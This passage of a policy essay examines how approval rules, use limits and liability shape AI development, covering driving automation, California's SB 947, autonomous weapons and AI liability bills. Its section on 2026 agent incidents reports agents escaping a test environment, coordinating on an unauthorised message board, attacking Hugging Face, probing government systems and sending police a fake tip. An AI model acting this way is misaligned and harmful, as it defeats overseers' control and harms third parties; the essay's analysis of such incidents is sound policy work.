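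The developer could also save the clerk's time by making results look so convincing that nobody examines them. Unless somebody tests how well the clerks are checking, the developer gains as much from this as from an honest explanation.

The effect of an intervention rule depends largely on how fast the human has to react. If a human must step in within a second, every delivery robot needs its own supervisor and the company saves no wages. If the robot can stop safely and wait, one person can supervise many. A robot that needs 6 minutes of help every two hours takes up 5% of a supervisor's time, so one supervisor could in principle handle 20 robots, though calls for help would sometimes overlap. That would cut the wage bill by 95% even under the rule. To save that much, the company has to build a robot that handles almost everything alone, which it would also need if the government dropped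 the rule.

### Driving

Car makers have worked under intervention rules for years. SAE International, an engineering body, publishes the standard scale of driving automation.

| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief help, such as emergency braking | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Supervises at all times |
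| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over when asked |
| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing, in those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a human could | Nothing |

The scale describes how the driver and the system share the work, and the maker partly decides that split. A car that can cross a city by itself is still Level 2 if the maker requires the driver to supervise throughout. From Level 3 up, the driver may look away for at least part of the trip, and regulators generally ask for much more proof of safety.

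In the EU, an authority must approve a vehicle before it goes on the road. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, makers in the United States certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks them afterwards. European countries also apply United Nations vehicle rules that the United States does not.

One of these, Regulation 79 on steering, limits the sideways acceleration of a lane-keeping system to 3 metres per second squared, according to The Drive's *Tesla Limits Autopilot In Europe Due To New UN/ECE Regulations*. Sideways acceleration is the square of the speed divided by the radius of the bend. At 100 km/h, a car under this limit can't steer itself round a bend with a radius of less than about 260 metres, even if its software could do so safely.

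Tesla responded by limiting how far its Autopilot software could turn the wheel in Europe and by making automated lane changes finish within five seconds of signalling. In December 2019 it warned European Model S and Model X owners of further restrictions, including a requirement to apply pressure to the steering wheel every 15 seconds. Electrek (2019) described the resulting Autopilot as much more limited than the North American version. A later update made European drivers start each lane change themselves on routes where the car had previously done so, according to IoT World Today's *Tesla Autopilot Faces Further European Restrictions*.

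The rules changed what European customers could buy. But Tesla kept selling the fuller version in North America, so it seems to have built the capability and held it back in Europe.

Another UN rule did more to encourage new capabilities. Regulation 157, adopted in June 2020, was the first binding international rule on Level 3 cars, according to Driving Vision News. At first it allowed a car to drive itself only in one lane and at up to 60 km/h. RDW's *ALKS* describes such a system as mainly a traffic-jam assistant. Werner's *UN Regulation extends automated driving up to 130 km/h* reports that an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automated lane changes from January 2023. The faster systems must be able to change lanes, according to a glossary entry from the British standards body, BSI (2023). A carmaker that wanted to sell a faster system therefore had to build automated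 lane changing, which is harder than keeping a car in one lane.

Few carmakers have found this worthwhile. Mercedes-Benz received the first approval under Regulation 157 in December 2021, for a system called Drive Pilot. In early 2026 it left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class because of weak demand and high costs, according to the German newspaper Handelsblatt. A Level 2 system can work on more roads, and its maker does not have to promise that the driver may look away.

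### How "driver assistance" came to cover a whole journey

Tesla has taken Level 2 further than most of its rivals. In October 2020 it began giving selected US customers software that could drive on city streets. California treats a vehicle as autonomous if it is Level 3 or above. A company that tests such vehicles there needs a permit and must report collisions and times when a driver had to take over. In letters to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles that year, Tesla classed its software as Level 2, so its customers' trips did not count as tests of an autonomous vehicle.

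The classification let Tesla both charge customers for the software while they supervised it and learn from their driving. Tesla describes the system as "trained on billions of kilometers of real-world driving data" (Electrek, 2026). In June 2025 Tesla opened a taxi service in Austin, Texas, with an employee in the passenger seat. In January 2026 it began offering some rides there with no employee in the car.

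Lighter rules probably helped Tesla fund and train its system, but driverless cars would have existed without those rules. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, designed its taxis to run with no driver and took them through California's permit process.

Waymo once tested a motorway system that a driver supervised. Its chief executive, John Krafcik, told reporters in 2017 that the company dropped the idea after employees napped, put on make-up and used their phones during tests. Rules that require a human to be ready to intervene rely on that person paying attention, but Waymo found that people stopped doing so when the automation worked well. It took this as a reason to make its cars more autonomous.

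Europe approved Tesla's system later and with more conditions. RDW gave it provisional approval for the Netherlands on 10 April 2026, after more than a year and a half of testing. According to Electrek, the tests covered more than 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads and over 4,500 track scenarios. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel, but sensors check that their eyes are on the road and their hands are free to take the wheel. A driver who keeps ignoring the warnings temporarily loses access to the system. RDW stresses that the car is not self-driving and that the driver remains responsible.

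The system did not fully fit the existing rules. According to Traficom, the Finnish transport regulator, EU law allows exemptions for new technology if the maker shows that it is at least as safe as the rules require. If EU countries authorise the exemption, the European Commission must then propose changes to the UN rule on driver assistance. In its letter *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, the road-safety group ETSC objects that this turns a decision about one product into a decision about future regulation, made behind closed doors. But the exemption route also gives developers a reason to build things the rules do not yet allow. The US ban on supersonic flight offered aircraft makers no similar route to carrying passengers over land.

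EU countries are due to vote on 15 December 2026 on whether to authorise Tesla's assisted driving system across the EU. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. A rejection would cancel the approvals that the Netherlands and nearly a dozen other countries have already given, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Under pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla tightened its driver monitoring and renamed the product from Full Self-Driving to Tesla Assisted Driving. It also cut the margin by which the car may exceed the speed limit from 50% to 10%, a change that the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved in early November (Afonso, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, 2026). France, once a prominent critic, now says it will vote in favour.

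These changes concern the driver, the name and the car's settings. They give Tesla a reason to get better at detecting inattentive drivers, but not to make the software worse at driving.

It is also unclear how well the monitoring works. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that a US congressman has asked the federal road-safety regulator about this. RDW says that the system improves road safety when drivers use it correctly. The road-safety group ETSC replies in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* that no public evidence supports this claim, and that US investigators are examining whether the American version runs red lights.

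In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for cars that need no driver. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that such a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver, and that makers must show this through simulation, track tests and road trials. Makers now have a defined standard to meet for driverless cars, so the Level 2 label may matter less in future.

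### "Solely" and "primarily" in California's workplace law

California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, is closer to an approval rule. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect in July 2027. On the same day, he signed the bill restricting AI that infers workers' emotions, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) gives the text of the law, which forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must have a human corroborate it. These two words create three situations, each of which gives software vendors a different reason to build. The last column is a prediction because the law is not yet in effect.

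| Role of the system in the decision | What the employer must do | What vendors have reason to build |
|---|---|---|
| Sole basis | Stop, because the law forbids it | A step at which a manager takes part |
| Primary basis | Have a human corroborate the output, notify the worker and describe the worker's data on request | Tools that gather evidence, record the review and write the notice |
| One input among several | Neither corroborate nor notify | Scores that managers combine with other evidence, or that vendors can describe that way |

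A ban on relying solely on software would be easy to satisfy by itself, because a manager could click "approve" on every recommendation. The rule on primary reliance makes this harder, but the law's definitions don't specify how much reliance counts as "primarily." To avoid the extra duties, an employer could add a brief supervisor's comment to each file and argue that the software was only one factor.

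Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system in a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. Employers need good records for either defence. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises them to document human reviews and to check whether their contracts with vendors cover transparency, data access and help with compliance.

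The human review could still be weak, because the reviewer may corroborate a score using the same data that produced it. If monitoring software wrongly recorded a worker as idle, comparing the score with that record would not reveal the mistake. A June draft required an independent investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026).

The same draft also came closer to a use ban, because it would have barred employers from making decisions about workers' jobs with software that predicts their behaviour, beliefs or intentions. The committee's examples include Perceptryx, which estimates which groups of workers are likely to leave or unionise. The final law bans employers only from predicting workers' use of their legal rights and from punishing them for it, so an employer may still buy software that predicts who will resign. The legislature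 dropped the provision most likely to shrink the market for a capability and kept the requirement for human review.

The fine is $500 per violation. If a proper review and notice cost $100, an employer that considered only the fine would comply if it thought the chance of being caught was above one in five. Workers may also win damages, so the deterrent could be stronger.

AB 2575, a health bill that California's legislature passed in the same session, is meant to make human review more meaningful. According to Tobey and colleagues, it would protect health workers' freedom to override an AI recommendation and prevent developers and hospitals from citing the worker's choice as a defense in court. That would make it less useful to add a human mainly to take the blame, and give developers more reason to help users spot bad recommendations.

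### Weapons

The United States has told the UN that it defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics say this definition could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles.

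US policy, set out in the 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a human to approve every attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces start using them. The directive exempts some systems from this review, such as human-supervised defences that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles.

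The directive can restrict development as well as deployment, because officials can stop a weapon at the first review, before a contractor builds it. The Pentagon is also the customer, so a refusal could remove most of the expected revenue. But the reviews are largely secret, so outsiders can't tell whether they have led anyone to drop a project. The directive may just as easily encourage autonomy by showing contractors how to get it approved.

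Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the same UN convention that produced the protocol on blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a binding treaty by 2026, but countries have not agreed on one.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues blame part of the difficulty on definitions. Some proposals cover only "full autonomy", and one influential definition covers only weapons that expand their own abilities beyond what humans expect. These definitions exclude most existing weapons. The paper lists 26 AI-enabled military systems, from drones to planning software, 14 of them in use by 2024.

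The paper also describes weapons that can switch between waiting for human authorisation and acting on their own. An approval rule would then govern which setting is used on a weapon that can already act alone. Armies have reason to want the autonomous setting, because an enemy can jam the radio link through which a human gives approval.

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon concerned limits that a developer set for its customer. In 2025 Anthropic had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. In late February 2026 President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, and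 some early court rulings favored the company while others favored the government.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon during the dispute. The wording it published prohibits its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the limit could weaken if the Pentagon changed its policy.

There is little sign that the dispute stopped anyone from developing a capability. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve their reliability. He accepted that such weapons might one day be important for defence. Anthropic objected to a use of its existing models, and the research it offered could have made that use more practical.

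The contract was also small, worth at most $200 million, or about 1.4% of the roughly $14 billion in annualised revenue that Anthropic reported in February 2026. The supply-chain designation threatened more revenue because it could have affected sales to other military contractors. The company was therefore under financial pressure to drop its limits.

### Proposals for general-purpose agents

Most proposals to limit general-purpose agents also start from levels of autonomy. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face go furthest in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). Their scale runs from a model that only processes text, through models that choose tools or carry out several steps, to one that writes and runs new code without human constraints. They argue that risk to people rises as users hand over more control. One of their examples is from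 1980, when US computers reported a Soviet missile attack and human cross-checks showed that it was a false alarm.

Mitchell and colleagues want to stop the development of fully autonomous agents, so their proposal doesn't depend on developers responding to lost revenue. But full autonomy is a hard boundary to apply. Coding agents already write and run new code, often inside a restricted environment. Whether one counts as fully autonomous depends largely on its permissions, which a user may be able to change in minutes.

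*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice separate from capability, so a developer could offer the same model at several levels. The paper defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An approver steps in only when the agent gets stuck or is about to do something consequential, while an observer can watch and press an emergency stop.

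They suggest that an independent body test agents and issue "autonomy certificates", each setting the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate in a given environment. Developers would then have a reason to show their agents work safely with less supervision. As with Regulation 157, this could steer research towards reliability, but it would also reward progress towards autonomy.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, sets rules for the company's own models. It ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code could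 therefore affect capabilities directly, but it is voluntary, and customers who don't want an agent that gives up can buy a different one from another company.

### Whether competition turns tools into agents

In the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen predicted that AI agents would outcompete the tools some people had hoped for, which would only give information and leave every action to humans. Branwen argued that agents are more useful economically, because a human who must approve each action is slow and expensive. Branwen also argued that agents can become more intelligent, because they can decide which data to collect, which experiments to run and how to use their computing time.

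The market has since moved in the direction Branwen expected, and leading developers now sell agents that complete long tasks. Tesla's history also fits the argument. Customers paid for driver assistance that did more and more of the driving, and the company used it as a step towards driverless taxis.

The economic argument is weaker if a limit applies to every competitor. Suppose handling an insurance claim costs €6 with an unsupervised agent and €10 if a human must approve the agent's work. If only one company promises human approval, its rivals can undercut it by up to €4. If the law requires every company to have a human approve the work, none can win customers by skipping that step. They would compete on the quality of the agent and the cost of the review, so a company that legally cut that cost from €4 to €2 would gain an advantage.

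SB 947 covers California employers of every size, so an employer that reviews dismissals properly need not fear that a local rival can lawfully skip the review. No such common limit exists for weapons, and a country that requires human approval may face an enemy that does not.

Some of the pressure remains even when a limit applies to every company. Each company in the insurance example would still save up to €4 a claim if the limit disappeared, so they all have a reason to lobby against it and prepare for its removal. How much they prepare depends on the cost. The agent already does all the work except the approval step, so an insurer's software supplier may only need to switch that step off.

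Branwen's second argument applies even if customers face limits on what they may do with an agent. A developer can let the agent choose its own actions in training, or in AI research inside the company, and then sell a version that asks for approval. The developer would still have the advantage of training it that way.

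## Making developers pay for harm

A liability rule lets a company sell an AI agent that acts without supervision, but may make the company pay if the agent does harm. Liability can also cover systems that nobody has bought. If a developer's agents break into another company's computers during a test, a ban on sales would not apply, but the victim could still try to sue.

### What each rule costs a developer

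Under negligence, a developer pays for harm its system causes only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays however careful it was. Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. In the United States, someone who claims a design was defective often has to show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative.

A hypothetical developer is choosing between two versions of an agent. The risky version would earn €100 million and has a 10% chance of causing €500 million of harm, so its expected harm is €50 million. The safer version would earn €80 million and has a 2% chance of causing the same harm, so its expected harm is €10 million. The table gives the developer's expected profit after damages.

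| Rule | Risky version | Safer version |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | €100 million | €80 million |
| Negligence | €50 million | €80 million |
| Product liability for a defective design | €50 million | €80 million |
| Strict liability | €50 million | €70 million |
| Strict liability, but the developer can pay at most €100 million | €90 million | €78 million |

The negligence row assumes that a court would consider it careless to add €40 million of expected harm for €20 million of extra profit. In a product liability case, the claimant could point to the safer version as the reasonable alternative. The developer of the safer version pays nothing under either rule, even though that version sometimes also causes harm.

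Strict liability has its greatest effect on whether a company builds something at all. If even the most careful version of an agent would earn €80 million and cause €100 million of expected harm, a careful developer would not have to pay for that harm under negligence and would still make €80 million. Under strict liability it would expect to lose €20 million, so it would have no reason to build the agent.

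In the last row of the table, the developer can't pay the full damage. It expects to pay only €10 million for the risky version and €2 million for the safer one, so it chooses the risky version again. With these numbers, any developer that could pay less than €250 million would do the same. Strict liability therefore deters small companies least, and even the largest company could not pay for a pandemic.

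### When liability slows research and when it redirects it

The effect on research depends on whether a new technology is more dangerous than the one it would replace. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, use a simple model in which a company's research effort is:

effort = extra profit + (old risk − new risk) × H

Each technology's risk is the chance that it injures someone, and H is the company's expected cost per injury, mainly from lawsuits. H is above zero even if the company is fully insured, because lawsuits take up employees' time and damage its reputation.

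If the new technology adds 0.1 to profit and is as risky as the old one, effort is 0.1. When H is 1, effort rises to 0.15 if the new technology cuts the risk of injury by 0.05, and falls to 0.05 if it raises the risk by the same amount. If it raises the risk by 0.1, research stops.

Effort on a very profitable technology is less sensitive to risk. If the technology adds 0.6 to profit, the same 0.05 increase in risk reduces effort only from 0.6 to 0.55. Liability may therefore do little to discourage work on a lucrative general-purpose model unless the expected damages are enormous.

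The earliest large study of liability and research, Viscusi and Moore (1993), covered large US manufacturers between 1980 and 1984. Galasso and Luo report that companies expecting higher liability insurance costs also did more research relative to their size, except where those costs were very high. The pattern came mainly from research on products rather than manufacturing processes. Viscusi and Moore concluded that liability usually encourages companies to design safer products. The correlation is only weak evidence for this, because companies with complicated products may both do more research and pay more for insurance.

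Galasso and Luo's 2017 study of medical devices is more convincing because it examines what happened after laws changed. Between 1985 and 2005, some US states capped the damages patients could win from doctors for non-economic harm, such as pain. Medical device patenting fell by an average of 15% after a state introduced a cap, and fell most in the fields where patients were most likely to sue.

The caps protected doctors, not device makers. Doctors who had less to fear from lawsuits probably had less reason to buy monitoring and diagnostic devices that help prevent mistakes, so companies developed fewer of them. The caps had no apparent effect on the most valuable patents, which suggests that patients lost less than the 15% figure implies. If AI follows the same pattern, a hospital or employer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes would want an agent that is easier to check, even if the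 developer faces no lawsuits.

Liability had the opposite effect on medical implants. Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products led to many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material. DuPont eventually won every case, but this took ten years and cost it over $40 million, when its revenue from the implants had been a few thousand dollars. Many suppliers decided the risk was not worth it and stopped selling materials to implant makers.

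Galasso and Luo compared implants with other medical devices, whose suppliers had not faced the same increase in risk. They left out the types of implant involved in the lawsuits because companies might have abandoned those anyway. Patenting in the two groups had grown in parallel before 1990. Implant patenting then immediately fell behind, and the gap grew over the next five years. According to Clancy, the shortfall averaged about 0.3–0.5 patents a year across implant categories, and new applications for regulatory approval also fell behind.

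In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing, making, testing or distributing the implants. Implant patenting then returned to its pre-1990 level relative to other devices. The recovery is strong evidence that liability caused the decline, because most other explanations would not predict a rebound at that point.

Protection from lawsuits also seems to have encouraged vaccine development. A US law of 1986 limited vaccine makers' liability and set up a fund to compensate people injured by certain vaccines, regardless of fault. Finkelstein (2004) studied this law and two other policies that made particular vaccines more profitable. Clancy reports that such policies led to more late-stage clinical trials. Companies run those trials on vaccines they have already invented, so the increase is weaker evidence about which vaccines they chose to start developing.

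DuPont's case is probably the most relevant to general-purpose AI. Unlike the revenue lost to a use ban, the cost of lawsuits does not depend on how much the developer earned in a sector. A model developer that earned very little from medical companies might refuse to serve them if it feared large claims. Companies building medical applications would struggle, as the implant makers did. The general model would keep improving for everyone else, so the refusal would affect who could use the capability more than whether it existed.

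### Lawsuits over chatbots and young users

Character.AI offers chatbots that play fictional or custom characters. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued its developer after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The central allegation was that "personalized" chatbot content contributed to his death, according to a George Mason University presentation (2026). The presentation also mentions seven lawsuits filed in California in 2025 over suicides by users of OpenAI's products.

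These cases depend partly on whether a chatbot is a product. The law firm Anderson Kill identifies three cases that could test this: Garcia's in Florida, another against Character.AI in Colorado, and *Raine v. OpenAI* in California. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* reports that the Florida judge let the product liability claim go ahead. Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and several others, so her case produced no verdict on the question.

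Both developers changed who could use their chatbots, and how. In November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced controls that let parents set hours when a teenager can't use ChatGPT and turn off features such as voice and memory. These changes did not alter what the underlying models could do, and adults could still have open-ended conversations with Character.AI's characters.

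The companies also changed how their models behaved. In late 2024 Character.AI introduced a separate model for teenagers, meant to steer away from romantic and other sensitive content. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had updated ChatGPT's main model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. By OpenAI's own measurements, responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations became 65–80% less common. OpenAI also added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot to the standard safety tests for its future models.

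OpenAI's update fits Galasso and Luo's model more closely, since the company put more work into making its product safer. Recognising distress and responding well to it is a capability, and OpenAI had to train its model to do it better. But neither company stopped developing chatbots that hold warm, personal conversations, which many of their customers want.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the lawsuits. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, 2025) describes a press conference on 28 October for a bill that would ban AI companions for minors. Character.AI announced its own restriction the next day. The company may have been responding to the threat of a ban as much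 as to the threat of damages.

### The agent incidents of 2026

In the chatbot cases, families sued over a product that people had chosen to use, while the agent incidents of 2026 harmed or threatened people who had no dealings with the system.

In July 2026 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, the AI company. OpenAI reported on 21 July that the agents were its own and had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a follow-up investigation by the evaluation group METR found that more than 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

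More incidents came to light that autumn. OpenAI agents had accessed data from the US Census Bureau and the financial markets regulator and had tried to hack the Department of Education's website, according to a headline on the Nextgov page *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

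US law may not make anyone pay for such incidents. Stanciuc reports that the main federal hacking law is hard to apply to an agent acting on its own because it requires proof of intent. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Paul Ohm of Georgetown University is more hopeful about civil claims. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he told a Senate hearing on 30 September that state law on negligence and similar wrongs could adapt to AI, but also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

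The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, think existing liability law would work better. That preference is hard to reconcile with the White House's March framework, which would have stopped states from penalising developers for unlawful acts by third parties. Relying on liability also leaves unsettled how developers and users should split the cost of any harm, since both influence what an agent does.

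### What the laws and bills would change

The measures differ mainly in what a victim has to prove.

| Measure | When the developer would pay | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU revised product liability directive | A defective product harmed someone, even if the maker was careful | Member countries must have it in national law by 9 December |
| EU AI Liability Directive | The developer was at fault, with easier rules of proof | Withdrawn |
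| AI LEAD Act (US) | An AI product was defective, or its maker failed to warn users or keep a promise about it | Introduced in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | An agent hacked a computer and the developer had not taken reasonable precautions | Introduced in autumn 2026 |
| CLAIM Act (US) | An AI system did harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | A model took an unintended action that harmed a third party | Discussion draft |

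The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but a court can order the maker to disclose evidence. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

But the directive would have been little help to Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it. It also generally applies to products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it may not cover agents that escape from a test. In 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in other cases. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

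The incidents have revived the argument in Europe. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that several members of the European Parliament see a gap in the law. They worry that the public and European businesses aren't fully protected when large AI companies run dangerous experiments. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, maintains that the AI Act already deals with the risks from autonomous agents.

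Of the American bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act is the most closely tied to a particular capability, hacking. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced it around the time of the September hearing. According to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and did not take reasonable precautions. A company that uses an agent would be liable if it knew the agent would recklessly cause damage.

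A developer could respond by making its agents worse at hacking, or by keeping the skill and adding safeguards. Safeguards seem much more likely, because the general training that gave Claude Mythos Preview its hacking skills is too useful to drop. The words "should have known" also matter, because a developer liable only for what it knew might avoid testing its agents for dangerous skills.

葉 reports that Murphy has said executives could go to prison. That would help when a company can't pay for the harm it causes, because bankruptcy limits what the company can lose but doesn't protect its executives from a criminal conviction.

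Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, released as a draft in October 2026, would go further on civil liability by holding developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) adds that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. In the earlier example, the developer of the safer agent would have to pay if the remaining 2% chance of harm came true, so it would gain from reducing that chance further, which it would not under negligence.

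The SAFE AI Act combines liability with direct regulation. An outline from three House members includes safety plans, incident reports, fines and emergency powers to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the discussion draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Covering unintended actions would help victims, because existing hacking law fails when nobody intended the attack.

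Senate leaders were also negotiating a separate bill in September. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would create a duty of care requiring developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also let the government block the release of some models and would override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text, so it was unclear whether the bill would also displace claims under state law. If it did, developers might face less liability for ordinary harms than they do now.

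### Aguirre's proposal to steer developers away from general agents

Most of these measures would make developers pay for harm and let them decide how to avoid causing it. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants liability rules to favour some kinds of AI over others. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he proposes the strictest liability for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence.

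Many useful systems have only one or two of these properties. A self-driving car is autonomous, but it only drives. A program that predicts protein shapes may do it better than any scientist, but it can't do anything else and doesn't act on its own. Aguirre argues that the combination of all three would let AI replace people across the economy and escape human control.

Under Aguirre's plan, developers of systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy would face strict liability, and a victim could recover the full amount from any company that shared responsibility. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Ordinary liability, which in the United States usually requires proof of fault, would apply to systems that are weak, narrow or passive, those trained with relatively little computing power, and those with strong guarantees of safety.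 The plan would also cap the computing power that anyone may use to train or run a model.

The difference between the two rules could change what a company builds even if both systems are equally dangerous. Suppose a general agent would earn €100 million and a set of narrow tools would earn €90 million. Each has a 2% chance of causing €1 billion of harm, or €20 million in expected harm. Victims can prove fault in a quarter of cases.

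| Rule | General agent | Narrow tools |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of fault for both | €95 million | €85 million |
| Strict liability for both | €80 million | €70 million |
| Strict liability for the general agent only | €80 million | €85 million |

The company prefers the narrow tools only when the two systems face different rules. If the general agent earned €120 million, the company would build it under any of the three. The proposal therefore works only if narrow tools are nearly as profitable as general agents, or if general agents are dangerous enough to lead to very large claims.

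A stricter rule for general agents is easier to justify if their developers are harder to hold accountable for harm. Victims may struggle to prove carelessness when an agent does something nobody foresaw, and the worst harms may exceed what any company can pay. If neither is true, ordinary strict liability for all AI would already make developers pay in proportion to the danger their products pose, and the extra penalty on generality would discourage some products that do more good than harm.

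The boundary would also be hard to draw. If adding an approval step made a system legally "passive", a developer could build the general agent, sell it with the step switched on, and face only ordinary liability until someone switched it off. The law would have to judge a system by what it could readily do, not only by how its developer sold it.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) has since published a simpler proposal, a model state law that would make developers of frontier AI models (the most advanced ones) strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or that no human was in control. This avoids arguments about whether an agent was truly autonomous, but it also means that a developer could not escape liability by making a frontier model less autonomous. To reduce its liability, the developer would have to make the model less likely to cause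 a catastrophe.

### Tracing harm, open models and insurance

Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but a victim still has to prove what caused the harm. A hacked company may never learn which model wrote the attack. If many companies use AI to screen job applicants, someone who is unemployed for a year can't easily show that one system was responsible.

Harm that isn't traced to the developer weakens the incentive just as the developer's lack of money does. In the first example, strict liability makes the developer choose the safer agent only if victims recover damages for at least half the harm. Below that, the risky agent is more profitable.

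One remedy is to make proof easier. The EU's revised directive does this through disclosure and presumptions. The AI LEAD Act would let claimants use circumstantial evidence of a defect, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*. Courts could also award successful claimants more than the damage they suffered. If only one victim in four could prove a claim, awarding four times the damage would restore developers' full incentive to prevent harm. But neither remedy works well when harm is spread across so many people that nobody loses enough to sue.

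Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, can't monitor how people use them or withdraw a dangerous version. If a company were fully liable for whatever strangers do with its model, it might stop releasing the weights. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open models, arguing that they strengthen defences and transparency.

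Lawmakers could make the person who modifies a model responsible for the result. The Future of Life Institute's model law on product liability would not treat the original developer as the manufacturer if a third party had "substantially altered" the AI model. The EU's directive has a similar rule for modified products, and it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

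The effect of liability depends heavily on what counts as a substantial alteration. If fine-tuning a model to remove its refusals shifts responsibility to whoever did it, the original developer has little reason to make its safeguards hard to remove. The person who removed them may also be anonymous or have no money. It would be better to hold the developer responsible for changes it could easily have foreseen, unless it had made them difficult. That would encourage research into safeguards that survive modification, though it would do little about developers abroad whom the courts can't reach.

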